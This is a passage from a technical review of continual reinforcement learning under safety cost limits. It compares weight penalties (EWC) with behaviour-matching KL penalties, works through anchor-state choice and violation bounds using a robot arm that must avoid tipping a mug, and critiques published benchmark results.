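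Distillation usually matches the whole distribution. Van de Ven and colleagues describe a popular form for classifiers that divides both networks' raw outputs by a temperature before comparing them. In the braking example, the old policy's raw outputs for brake and swing differ by 4. A temperature of 4 reduces this difference to 1 and makes the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The rare action then counts for more in the comparison, which would partly correct the weakness of KL(old‖new).

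Matching critic outputs instead means penalising the squared difference between old and new value estimates. Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget the Critic*, do this for agents that have no separate actor and simply take the action with the highest estimated value. Each stored entry holds a state, one action and that action's value, so the penalty doesn't cover the other actions in that state, which could matter for safety. Suppose the stored entry gives braking a value of 10, and the old estimate for swinging was 2. If later training raises the estimate for swinging to 12 and leaves braking at 10, the agent swings, but the penalty is zero. Storing the values of all actions would close this gap.

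Stored values also become outdated. Poole and colleagues periodically refresh the values for the task being trained, but not those for other tasks. For agents with a separate actor, matching the critic's outputs as well as the actor's seems to be a mistake. In *Disentangling Transfer*, even a small penalty on the reward critic's outputs lowered average performance from 0.82 to 0.77. *Continual World* gives a reason to leave the critic out of the penalty, since it is used only during training and needs to be accurate only on the current task. A cost critic that filters actions would be an exception, because the agent relies on it in every task.

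### Choosing the anchor states

The anchor states should normally come from the old task. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already include a KL penalty or limit, but they compute it on the current task's states, which doesn't stop the arm from changing what it does at the faucet. Luo and colleagues tested such a penalty on models that answer questions about images, and found that it failed to reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) also measures distance from the latest policy, so many small steps can add up to a large change. Coursey and colleagues found in 2025 that agents trained with CPO still forgot earlier tasks.

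States from the current task can work if the tasks look alike and a frozen copy of the old policy labels those states. Van de Ven and colleagues describe this approach, known as learning without forgetting. It could plausibly work for the arm, since the mug is on the table in every task. But the button task may put the gripper in positions where the old policy never practised, and the old policy's response there may not be worth copying.

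The simplest way to choose states for a behaviour penalty is to sample old ones at random, which Poole and colleagues describe as typical. If 1% of states are hazardous, they make up about 1% of the average, just as in EWC. Unlike EWC, a behaviour penalty uses stored states, so someone can later find the hazardous ones and give them more weight.

The timing of the sample also matters. *Disentangling Transfer* stores a million steps of experience and trains on each task for a million steps, so the sample includes the agent's clumsy early attempts. For the arm, these would include many near-collisions that a trained policy rarely meets. The arm wouldn't copy its early mistakes, because the trained actor supplies the labels. With a smaller store, the sample would contain only states from the end of training. Poole and colleagues address this limitation by adding samples throughout training.

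Methods that look for representative states don't solve the problem of rare hazards, which are unrepresentative almost by definition. In *Function-Space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier behaviour penalties for ignoring the data outside their chosen subset, and build a compact summary that includes a contribution from every data point. This summary helps preserve a function as a whole, but a safety penalty needs a different way of choosing states.

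Choosing states with a high V_C would mostly select states where the mug has already fallen. The table below extends the previous section's example, in which the old policy swings 1% of the time beside the mug, at a total cost of 36,000. Here the old policy heads towards the mug in 5% of episodes.

| State | V_C | Difference in Q_C between best and worst action |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to approach the mug | 18 | 360 |
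| Beside the upright mug | 360 | 36,000 |
| Mug on its side, 400 steps left | 36,000 | 0 |
| Mug on its side, 10 steps left | 900 | 0 |

Ranking states by V_C puts a fallen mug above the hazardous state, beside the upright mug, until only four steps remain, even though anchoring the policy where the mug has already fallen protects nothing. V_C is low beside the upright mug because the old policy brakes well.

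Another option is to take the states shortly before recorded violations. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) uses these states for a different purpose. It trains a model on them to predict danger, then lowers the reward based on that prediction. It treats the last 5 steps before a catastrophe as dangerous in most of its games, but needed 20 steps in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole. With a shorter window, some Cart-Pole runs survived for millions of steps and others failed often.

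The choice of window length would also matter for anchor states. If the arm needs ten steps to stop, a window of five steps contains only states in which the mug will fall whatever the arm does. The recorded actions led to the violation, so the finished policy has to relabel the states, and someone should check that it avoids the mug when started from them.

In principle, the best way to choose anchor states is to rank states by how much Q_C differs between actions. For continuous actions, one could sample perhaps twenty actions in each state and compare their estimates. The cost critic can therefore also select anchor states, and it doesn't need protection from forgetting to do so, because it ranks the states once, at the end of faucet training, when its estimates are still up to date. Its estimates are still less reliable for actions that a safe policy rarely takes, so it should rank states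 from the whole of training, including the period when the arm still knocked the mug over.

Hazard anchors should also interfere less with new learning. With a single output head, a penalty on all old states may pull the arm towards the faucet when it should go to the button, unless the observation makes clear which task the arm is doing. Hazard anchors should avoid this conflict because braking beside a mug is right in both tasks. They don't guarantee that every safety-critical state is covered, however. *SafeAdapt* (2026) proves that safe behaviour survives an update, but its proof requires covering all such states, which limits it to small, discrete environments.

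### From behaviour to cost

To translate a difference in behaviour into a difference in cost, define the cost advantage A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) − V_C(s), where both estimates are for the old policy. It measures how much one action raises the expected future cost compared with what the old policy would do on average. Achiam and colleagues start from an exact identity:

J_C(π_new) − J_C(π_old) = 1/(1−γ) · mean of A_C(s,a) over states and actions of π_new

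The states in the average are those that the new policy visits (with later ones discounted). As *ACPO* (2023) points out for the undiscounted version, no one has data on those states until the new policy has run. Achiam and colleagues replace them with the old policy's states and bound the error:

J_C(π_new) − J_C(π_old) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · mean of A_C(s,a) + [2γε/(1−γ)²] · √( ½ · mean KL(π_new‖π_old) )

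Both means on the right now use states from the old policy, and the actions in A_C come from the new one. ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same inequality to bound the worst case for a single policy update.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and a mean KL divergence of 0.01, the last term is

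2 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 × √0.005 = 1,980 × 0.0707 ≈ 140

If the cost per step is at most 1, the largest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound allows an increase of 140, so it rules out nothing. Reducing this term to 1 would require a mean KL divergence of about 0.0000005.

Even ε = 0.1 is optimistic for the arm. Suppose a tipped mug incurs a cost of 1 per step and stays down, so a swing leads to a discounted cost of nearly 100. If the policy's probability of braking falls from 0.982 to 0.5, the expected cost in that state rises by about 48. With ε = 48, the same term is about 67,000. One badly changed hazardous state can make ε this large even if the average KL divergence is tiny, because ε is a maximum over all states.

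Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that their theory implies steep penalties when γ is close to 1, and in practice they use a fixed limit on the KL divergence. *ACPO* derives a version for the long-run average cost, but it assumes that every state can eventually be reached again, which isn't true within an episode if the arm can't set the mug upright.

Still, the identity suggests a more direct penalty than KL. One could store old states with a frozen copy of the cost critic and penalise the new policy only when its actions have a positive cost advantage. The arm could then change its behaviour freely wherever that is harmless. The frozen critic doesn't become outdated for this purpose, because the identity uses the old policy's estimates.

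### A simpler bound on violations

Counting disagreements gives a clearer result. Suppose that at every state the agent can reach, the old and new action probabilities differ by at most α in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Run both policies on the old task from the same start and with the same random events. It is possible to link their random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. As long as they agree, they are in the same state and incur the same cost. The chance that they disagree at least once in H steps is at most Hα, so

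P(violation under π_new) ≤ P(violation under π_old) + Hα

For H = 100 and α = 0.001, the chance of a violation rises by at most 0.1. The increase can come close to this limit. If the old policy never swings and the new one swings with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps, and every swing knocks the mug over, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095.

The requirement is strict for the mug. An episode has 500 steps and can cost at most 45,000. If the old policy's cost is 400 and the limit is 900, the cost must not rise by more than 500. Guaranteeing this requires 500 × α × 45,000 ≤ 500, so α can be at most about 0.00002.

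The condition can be relaxed slightly by letting α be the average difference over the old policy's states, because until the policies first disagree, the agent is in a state that the old policy would also have reached. This average can be estimated from a random sample of the old policy's states, but not from hazardous states alone.

The bound from Luo and colleagues uses the KL divergence directly and grows more slowly with the length of the episode. If B is the range of possible total rewards, then

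|change in expected reward| ≤ B · √( (H/2) · mean KL(π_old‖π_new) )

The proof is for models that write text one token at a time. The result also holds for a robot on an unchanged task, because the probabilities of the environment's responses are the same for both policies and cancel out. If the reward is 1 when the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise, B equals 1. With H = 100 and a KL divergence of 0.01, the chance of a violation then rises by at most 0.71. This is much more informative than the 140 above, but still useless for an operator. Limiting the rise to 0.1 would require a KL divergence of 0.0002.

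All of these bounds compare two policies on the old task, which here means the faucet with the same table, mug and arm as before. They don't limit how often the arm hits the mug while it learns to push the button, or what happens at the faucet if the table has since become more slippery.

### The same response to more hazards

Anchoring the policy only on hazardous states preserves how the arm responds to a hazard, but not how often it encounters one. In the table's example, the old policy goes near the mug in 5% of episodes and then swings 1% of the time, for an average cost of 0.05 × 0.01 × 36,000 = 18. Suppose button training teaches the arm a shorter path that passes close to the mug ten times per episode. Its action probabilities beside the mug are unchanged, so the penalty is zero. But the chance of tipping the mug during an episode rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the average cost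 rises to about 3,400, above the limit of 900.

This is consistent with both bounds. The policies now differ at the earlier states where the arm can either approach or not, and the anchor set doesn't include those states. In Achiam and colleagues' identity, the extra cost also arises there, because each approach adds about 360 to the expected future cost.

Ranking states by differences in Q_C doesn't easily fix the problem. The difference is 360 for the approach decision and 36,000 for the state beside the mug, so a short list of the highest-ranked states would include only the state beside the mug. The better the old policy is at braking, the lower the approach decision ranks, because the critic's estimates are based on the arm braking safely when it gets there. That is reasonable for one approach, but the risks add up over many.

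A mixed anchor set seems more sensible, with some states beside the mug, some from the steps leading up to it and a random sample of the rest. The random sample helps keep the old, wider path around the mug, while the states beside the mug protect the braking response, which a random sample would mostly miss. The states leading up to the mug are the most likely to make the new task harder to learn, because the quickest route to the button may go past the mug.

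## Calculation: two weights and three states under both penalties

For small changes to a policy, a weight penalty with the full Fisher matrix and a KL penalty on the same states are almost equal. They differ more when the changes are large or the penalties are computed on different states, and EWC increases the difference by keeping only the diagonal of the matrix. A policy with two weights is small enough that we can calculate by hand how much these differences matter for a hazard.

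### The Fisher information as the curvature of the KL divergence

Take a single state and let K(θ) be the KL divergence between the old action probabilities and the current ones:

K(θ) = Σ_a π_old(a) · [log π_old(a) − log π_θ(a)]

At the old weights θ*, the two policies are identical and K is zero. K can't be negative, so θ* is a minimum and the slope there is zero as well. The effect of a small change therefore depends on the second derivative. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives a short proof that this second derivative is the Fisher matrix. Only log π_θ depends on θ, and differentiating it twice gives

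∂² log π_θ = ∂²π_θ / π_θ − (∂ log π_θ)(∂ log π_θ)ᵀ

Averaging the first term over the old policy's actions at θ* cancels the π_θ in the denominator and leaves Σ_a ∂²π_θ(a). The probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is zero. The second term, after the minus sign in K, becomes the average of (∂ log π)(∂ log π)ᵀ, which is the Fisher matrix F. For a small change Δ in the weights,

K(θ* + Δ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

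with an error of third order in Δ, as *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) notes. Averaging over the anchor states gives the full-matrix weight penalty with λ = β.

KL(new‖old) has the same second derivative at θ*, so the choice of direction matters only for larger changes.

### Two moves with the same diagonal penalty

Suppose the arm can only brake or swing, and it brakes with probability σ(w·φ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The vector w holds the two weights, φ holds two features of the state, and w·φ is the logit. The first feature is 1 when the gripper is close to an object and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 when the object ahead is the mug and −1 when it is the button. Faucet training ended at w = (2, 2).

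Beside the mug, φ is (1, 1), so the logit is 4 and the arm brakes with probability 0.982. In front of the button, φ is (1, −1), so the logit is 0 and the arm brakes half the time. The button task rewards braking there because the arm has to stop to press the button. In a third state, φ is (0, 1), and the gripper is still some way from the mug but moving fast towards it. This table gives the braking probabilities before and after two possible moves.

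| Weights | Beside the mug | At the button | Approaching the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), old | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For now, we consider only the first two states and compute both penalties from the state beside the mug. Moving the weights to (4, 0) solves the button task and doesn't change the arm's response beside the mug. Moving them to (0, 0) ruins that response and has no benefit.

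The gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)φ for braking and −pφ for swinging. Averaging the squares gives F = p(1 − p)φφᵀ, and with p = 0.982 every entry of this matrix is 0.0177. The diagonal penalty uses only the squared change in each weight, which is 4 for both weights in both moves:

(λ/2) × 0.0177 × (4 + 4) ≈ 0.071λ

It therefore can't distinguish the harmless move from the harmful one. The full matrix squares the combined change, Δ_1 + Δ_2, which is 2 − 2 = 0 for the first move and −2 − 2 = −4 for the second. The penalties are 0 and

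(λ/2) × 0.0177 × 16 ≈ 0.14λ

The KL divergence is also 0 for the first move. For the second, KL(old‖new) is about 0.60 nats, the same as in the previous section's braking example.

With λ = β, the full-matrix penalty for the harmful move is less than a quarter of the KL penalty because F comes from a point where the policy was very confident. As the braking probability falls from 0.982 to 0.5, p(1 − p) rises from 0.018 to 0.25, but the weight penalty still uses 0.018. The quadratic approximation is good for small changes. If the logit beside the mug falls by 0.1, the KL divergence is only 3% larger than the approximation, but it is 1.4 times as large as the approximation for a fall of 1 and 4.3 times as large for a fall of 4.

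The quadratic formula also penalises extra caution as heavily as lost caution. Raising the logit beside the mug from 4 to 8 makes the arm brake almost every time, and the full-matrix penalty is again 0.14λ. KL(old‖new) is 0.054 nats, less than a tenth of its value when the logit is lowered from 4 by the same amount.

### The price of a strong diagonal penalty

To see how much the diagonal penalty slows new learning, let the button task's loss be −log p, where p is now the probability of braking at the button. The task pushes the first weight up and the second down, each with a force of 1 − p. When each weight has moved a distance m, the penalty pulls it back with a force of 0.0177λm. At λ = 100 the forces balance at m ≈ 0.22, so training stops near w = (2.22, 1.78), and the arm brakes at the button with a probability of only 0.61.

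Here the penalty makes no difference in the state beside the mug, because plain training would also move the weights along (1, −1) and leave the logit there at 4. A large λ helps only if the new task would otherwise weaken the old response. We can measure that benefit with a different new task, which rewards swinging in a state with the same features as the one beside the mug, (1, 1). Its loss is the negative log probability of swinging. Each row of the next table gives the results of training on the two tasks separately.

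| Penalty | Button task: braking at the button | Opposing task: braking beside the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Diagonal, λ = 10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Diagonal, λ = 100 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| KL, β = 30 | approaches 1 | 0.95 |

A diagonal penalty strong enough to stop the opposing task also blocks most of the harmless learning. The KL penalty gives the same protection beside the mug without restricting learning on the button task, however large β is.

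### A hazard missing from the anchor states

The third state reverses this result. When the arm moves fast towards the mug, the old policy brakes with probability 0.88. That probability falls to 0.50 at weights (4, 0), but a KL penalty anchored only beside the mug is still zero. Training can move the weights further, to (5, −1), where the arm brakes with probability 0.998 at the button and 0.27 on the fast approach, and the penalty remains zero.

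The diagonal penalty with λ = 100 keeps braking on the approach at 0.86. This is partly luck, because the approach depends on the second weight, which got its importance from the state beside the mug. If it had depended instead on a third weight that had no effect beside the mug, EWC wouldn't have protected braking on the approach. Hazards in a real network probably share many weights, so some accidental protection seems likely, but we can't rely on it for a particular hazard.

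The arm can still learn the button task when the approach is added to the anchor states. Fixing both anchor logits exactly would fix both weights, but the KL penalty allows them to change and is small when the change adds caution. At w = (6, 2), the logits are 8 beside the mug, 2 on the approach and 4 at the button, so the arm solves the new task and is at least as careful as before in both hazardous states. The KL penalty averaged over the two anchors is 0.027 nats, compared with 0.16 for (4, 0).

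Under the KL penalty with β = 30 and both anchors, training settles at a braking probability of 0.82 at the button, 0.99 beside the mug and 0.86 on the approach. A diagonal penalty with λ = 100 and Fisher information from the same two states gives 0.62 at the button and 0.87 on the approach. Both penalties retain braking on the approach almost equally well, but the KL penalty allows much more new learning at the button. Its advantage in this example depends on including the right states, which supports the mixed anchor set proposed in the previous section.

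### Distance in weights and in function in real networks

A two-weight policy can't show how often large networks behave this way. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) compared the two kinds of distance during ordinary training. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and, after every epoch (a full pass through the data), saved the weights and the outputs on a fixed set of images. The weight distance was the Euclidean distance between two sets of weights, and the function distance was the corresponding distance between outputs.

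A given change in the weights changed the outputs more early in training than it did later, and the ratio between the two changes steadied only around the time the test error stopped improving. The distances that the weights and outputs moved from one epoch to the next were negatively correlated for most of training, but their distances from the starting point rose together. Networks that started from different random weights moved further apart in weight space, although their outputs at first changed in nearly the same way.

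This is good evidence against treating raw weight distance as a measure of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about EWC, which scales each change by its Fisher information. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the scaled distance in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. Across many runs, a quadratic curve based on the Fisher-weighted change in the weights explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, while one based on KL(old‖new) explained 96%.

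They measured that KL divergence on the new task's inputs, whereas a behaviour penalty normally uses old states. In the two-weight policy, moving to either (4, 0) or (2, −2) raises the logit at the button to 4, so both moves give a KL divergence of about 1.32 nats there. But the first move leaves the probability of braking beside the mug at 0.98, while the second lowers it to 0.50. KL divergence on the new task may therefore predict average forgetting well without revealing a particular hazard.

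The relationship is also weaker in language models, where it explained 71% of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each correlation is based on only six models, so this is weak evidence either way.

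It is harder to determine how much of EWC's error comes from the diagonal and how much from the quadratic formula. In *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023) attribute the error to the quadratic formula and argue that even its exact version can perform poorly. They also tested a method that keeps some of the interactions between weights in the same layer. On images of digits with shuffled pixels, it reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for EWC and about 95% to 97% for methods that store examples, so restoring the interactions closed nearly the whole gap between EWC and those methods. On the harder Split CIFAR-100, it reached only 72.6%, compared with 71.6% for EWC and 78.3% for the best method with stored examples.

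Some caution is needed with these EWC scores, because set-up and tuning can evidently affect a score more than the choice of method does. Dhawan and colleagues list EWC at 63.1% on Split MNIST, while van de Ven obtained 99.1% on a version with a separate output layer for each task, after searching over λ.

### Storage and computing

The four-legged robot in Coursey and colleagues' 2025 study has 105 inputs and 8 motor torques. An actor with two hidden layers of 64 units would have

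(105 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 8 + 8) = 11,464 weights

including the constant terms. At two numbers per weight, EWC stores 22,928 numbers per task. A behaviour penalty with 1,000 anchor states stores 105 inputs, 8 action means and 8 standard deviations for each state, or 121,000 numbers. Saving a frozen copy of the network instead of the action distributions barely helps, at 116,464.

A behaviour penalty with the same storage as EWC could keep only 189 states. That may be enough to estimate an average, since Benjamin and colleagues generally needed only a few hundred examples to estimate function distance to within a few percent. But if 1% of states are hazardous, a random sample of 189 would contain about two of them. With so little memory, it would be better to choose the states deliberately.

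For large networks the comparison reverses, because EWC's storage grows with the number of weights, while the storage for each anchor state does not. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that EWC stores 1,148,820 numbers for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 400 units, which is equivalent to storing 1,465 images. They appear to have assumed 1,024 inputs, although an MNIST image has 784 pixels. With 784 inputs, EWC stores 956,820 numbers, equivalent to about 1,220 images. With 2,000 units per layer, the equivalent is about 14,300 images.

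For language models, the format of the anchors affects storage more than their number does. For a model with 3 billion weights, EWC stores 6 billion numbers. A thousand anchor texts of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) take a million numbers. But saving the probability of every possible next token at each position, with a vocabulary of 150,000, would take 150 billion. Keeping a frozen copy of the old model to compute these probabilities when needed brings the total to just over 3 billion, about half of what EWC needs.

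EWC does most of its extra computing once per task, when it estimates the Fisher information. Van de Ven's Split CIFAR-10 runs took 627 seconds without a penalty, 668 seconds with an exact Fisher estimate from 500 images per task, and 972 seconds with one from all the images. Once the estimate is made, the penalty needs only a few operations per weight at each update. A behaviour penalty has to run the network on anchor states and compute gradients at every update. If the anchor batch is as large as the training batch, this roughly doubles the computing per update, and a frozen copy of the network adds another forward pass unless its outputs are already saved. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that large anchor sets can require a lot of computing, though drawing a small batch at each update limits this. On a physical robot, collecting new experience may take so much longer than updating the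 network that the difference in computing between the two penalties hardly matters.

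## Controlled experiments: weight penalties in task sequences with cost limits

Only a few published experiments combine a sequence of tasks with a limit on cost, and most of them test EWC. EWC did not keep costs low by itself in any of them. Costs fell when the agent also trained on a cost signal, but only one experiment, on a robot arm, separates the effect of that signal from that of the weight penalty.

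### Running robots that lose and regain legs

In 2025, Coursey and colleagues tested two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The robots are rewarded mostly for running forwards, and each step above a speed limit (3.21 m/s for HalfCheetah) has a cost of 1. Every million steps, the simulator removes legs or puts them back. HalfCheetah trains for four million steps with its body intact, two million without its back leg and two million without its front leg. The damage is drastic because, with milder changes such as a different mass or friction, the agent could learn one policy that handled every task and didn't need a continual-learning method.

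They compared constrained policy optimization (CPO), PPO with EWC, and Safe EWC, which is PPO with EWC trained on r − κC instead of r. They set κ to 5 by dividing PPO with EWC's highest reward by the highest cost. The table gives averages for the intact HalfCheetah over five runs with different random seeds. The third column is the percentage drop in reward from the end of one visit to the start of the next.

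| Method | Total cost | Reward lost between visits | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 787 | 47% | 2,034 |
| PPO with EWC | 25,044 | 26% | 4,690 |
| Safe EWC | 680 | 20% | 2,693 |

PPO with EWC never trains on cost, so it runs as fast as it can. A standard HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps, so an agent that stays exactly at the speed limit earns a reward of at most about 3,210. Safe EWC reached 84% of that and CPO only 63%. Their costs differ by only about two standard errors. The difference was much clearer when Coursey and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with newly tuned settings, with a cost of 433 for Safe EWC and 832 for CPO.

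The damaged robots rarely reach the speed limit. Without its front leg, HalfCheetah earned a reward of about 1,400 under PPO with EWC, which means it averaged at most 2 m/s, and its total cost was 707. An agent training on the damaged body therefore gets little cost signal, and it can exceed the limit again once the leg is restored. This makes the return to the intact body a good test of whether the agent has retained the constraint, but the published total covers the whole visit, not just the first few episodes.

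The cost curves provide some indirect evidence. On the intact HalfCheetah, Safe EWC had higher costs than CPO at first but lower costs by the fourth visit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that Safe EWC may help the agent remember the speed limit. However, the agent also trained against the cost signal for another million steps on each visit, which could have lowered the costs without any memory.

The Ant results are less useful for studying forgetting, because the agents trained with PPO learned slowly and kept improving throughout the sequence. Both EWC agents did far better on the intact Ant at the start of a visit than at the end of the previous one. Once the agents could run, the costs followed the same pattern as for HalfCheetah, with totals on the intact Ant of 874 for CPO, 11,543 for PPO with EWC and 323 for Safe EWC.

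These totals can't be sums over every training step, as the paper's formula describes. A reward of 4,690 in 1,000 steps means an average speed of at least 4.69 m/s, and an agent that runs this fast for much of a million-step visit should accumulate a cost of several hundred thousand, not 25,044. The figures would make sense if the code recorded the average cost per episode about fifty times per visit and added up those records. PPO with EWC would then break the speed limit on about 500 steps per episode and CPO on about 16, which is consistent with the limit of 25 per episode that the 2026 study gives for CPO. This explanation is a guess, but the ratios between methods hold even if it is wrong.

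### Stronger penalties without better memory

Before the main experiment, Coursey and colleagues trained PPO with EWC on the intact HalfCheetah and then without its back leg, using λ values of 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100. Every value reduced forgetting compared with plain PPO, but raising λ did not reliably reduce it further. They chose 10 because it gave the steadiest performance on the intact body while still letting the agent learn to move without the leg. The sweep tracked reward, so it provides no evidence on whether a larger λ would better keep the agent within a cost limit it had learned earlier.

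A large enough λ must stop forgetting, because it freezes every weight with any importance. The sweep therefore suggests either that λ = 100 was still too small or that some weights that mattered had estimated importances close to zero. The second explanation would fit the problems with diagonal and averaged Fisher estimates described earlier.

Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in a simulated car that learns four parking tasks in turn. The tasks differ only in the angle of the parking space, and there is no cost limit, although a crash ends the episode. With plain PPO, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.904 by the end of the sequence. With EWC, it fell by 0.818, 0.813 and 0.820 for λ values of 0.5, 1 and 10. Reducing the importance of older tasks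 over time helped slightly, but the smallest fall was still 0.764.

Nolle and colleagues also trained PPO on a random mixture of the four tasks, and it learned each task about as well as when trained on that task alone. One set of weights can therefore solve all four tasks, which makes it harder to attribute EWC's poor results to a lack of network capacity. The EWC penalty failed to keep the network near such weights during training.

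They also argue that a strong penalty may make new tasks harder to learn, because forward transfer fell from 0.062 to 0.031 when λ rose from 1 to 10. But they measure forward transfer by testing the agent on each task just before it trains on that task. This shows how much earlier learning helps before training, not how well the agent learns the task during training.

*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides evidence that EWC interferes with learning rare cases. In a planner for self-driving cars, EWC limited forgetting in general, but its rate of unsolved hard cases was 0.396, the highest of all the methods compared. It also forgot the hard cases more than usual. A possible explanation is that the importance estimates come mostly from ordinary driving, but the experiment did not test this, and it had no cost limit.

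### Eight methods on three benchmarks

The 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues adds five methods and a third benchmark, Safe Continual World, which contains the faucet, button and drawer tasks with the coffee mug. Two of the methods are plain PPO and CF-EWC, the version of EWC that gives costly samples less weight in the Fisher information. PPO-Lag combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. CPPO-PID does the same but adjusts the multiplier using the current violation, the accumulated violation and the recent change in cost. The fifth method, experience replay, fills half of each PPO update with old experience.

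The next table gives averages over tasks and five seeds. Forgetting is the reward lost between visits, divided by the difference between initial and final reward.

| Method | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah cost | Ant forgetting | Ant cost | Mug success | Mug cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.24 | 7,368 | 0.02 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.24 | 6,423 | 0.01 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
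| CF-EWC | 0.22 | 6,294 | 0.01 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 0.18 | 393 | 0.05 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CPO | 0.59 | 496 | 0.30 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.28 | 831 | 0.00 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.24 | 577 | 0.01 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Experience replay | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – | – |

Adding EWC to PPO made little difference. Forgetting on HalfCheetah was 0.242 both with and without it. With EWC, total cost was 13% lower on HalfCheetah, 20% higher on Ant and 16% higher on the mug tasks, but each difference is smaller than the variation between runs. If the increase on Ant is real, it is probably because the agent with EWC moved faster, since it also earned about 11% more reward.

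CPO forgot more than the EWC agents in the 2025 study, but much of the advantage that the study attributed to EWC may come from using PPO. Plain PPO has no protection against forgetting, yet it forgot less than half as much as CPO on HalfCheetah. CPO builds on a different algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and it converged faster on Ant, so it had more performance to lose at each task switch.

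CF-EWC's costs stayed within about 3% of those of plain EWC. The method's printed algorithm subtracts cost from reward, although according to the text, CF-EWC omits this step. The results suggest the text is right, because an agent trained on the reduced reward should have had costs closer to those of Safe EWC.

The differences in forgetting fit the earlier argument that CF-EWC acts partly like a smaller λ. On the mug tasks, where a step can cost 90, forgetting rose from 0.37 with plain EWC to 0.51 with CF-EWC. On the running robots, where a step costs at most 1 and therefore keeps at least half its weight, forgetting fell slightly. Coursey and colleagues interpret that fall as a benefit of letting the agent forget unsafe behaviour, but it is only 0.02 on HalfCheetah and 0.002 on Ant.

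Experience replay had low costs on HalfCheetah because it hardly learned to run. Its final reward was 505, compared with 2,079 for PPO. It ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

### Lower costs from an arm that fails its tasks

On the mug tasks, Safe EWC reduced total cost from 130,000 with plain EWC to about 25,000, but it also reduced the success rate from 88% to 14%. Coursey and colleagues consider it the best compromise between success, forgetting and safety on this benchmark, but the results for each task make that hard to accept.

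| Method | Faucet: success, cost | Button: success, cost | Drawer: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 90%, 289,831 | 100%, 4,296 | 77%, 42,504 |
| PPO with EWC | 79%, 236,858 | 100%, 39,557 | 85%, 114,344 |
| Safe EWC | 3%, 16,750 | 39%, 42,172 | 0%, 16,121 |

Safe EWC had a lower cost than plain EWC only on the faucet and drawer tasks, neither of which Safe EWC ever learned. On the button task, which it partly learned, its cost was slightly higher than plain EWC's. Plain PPO pushed the button every time at about a tenth of the cost. These averages are noisy. For plain EWC, the standard deviation exceeds the mean on every task, probably because the agent knocked the mug over far more often in a few runs than in the rest. Still, the table shows no sign that Safe EWC learned to do these tasks while avoiding the mug.

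EWC probably didn't stop the arm from learning, since PPO succeeded almost equally often with and without it. κ is a more likely cause. A step over the speed limit reduces a running robot's reward by 5, but with the same κ, a fallen mug reduces the arm's reward by 450 at every step. The 2025 rule for choosing κ divides the highest reward by the highest cost. The total cost can reach 45,000 in a mug episode but at most 1,000 in a running episode, so the rule would give a much smaller κ for the mug task unless its rewards were also 45 times larger.

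PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID have no fixed κ, but they also failed at most attempts, possibly because of their cost limit. Coursey and colleagues set it to 25, reasoning that tilting the mug by 25 degrees should be fine. But they describe the constraint as a limit on cumulative cost, which adds up the tilt at every step. A limit of 25 would then allow a tilt of 25 degrees for a single step, or an average of 0.05 degrees over the episode. An arm that knocks the mug over with 400 steps left incurs a cost of 36,000, which is 1,440 times the limit for an episode.

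The published totals don't show whether Safe EWC met such a limit. Each visit contains 4,000 episodes, so if 25,014 is a sum over all steps, the average cost was about 6 per episode. If it is a sum of averages recorded at the rate that seems to fit HalfCheetah, the average was about 250.

### The rise in cost at a switch

CPO's cost jumped at the first switch from the faucet to the button and again when the task sequence repeated. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

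The first jump may have little to do with forgetting, because the arm had never practised reaching for the button. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the arm had already trained for two million steps on the button task with the mug on the table. It suggests that the arm lost some of the caution it had learned there while training on the drawer and then the faucet again. Still, a study of retention would need to report the size of the jump over several seeds and compare it with the cost at the end of the previous visit.

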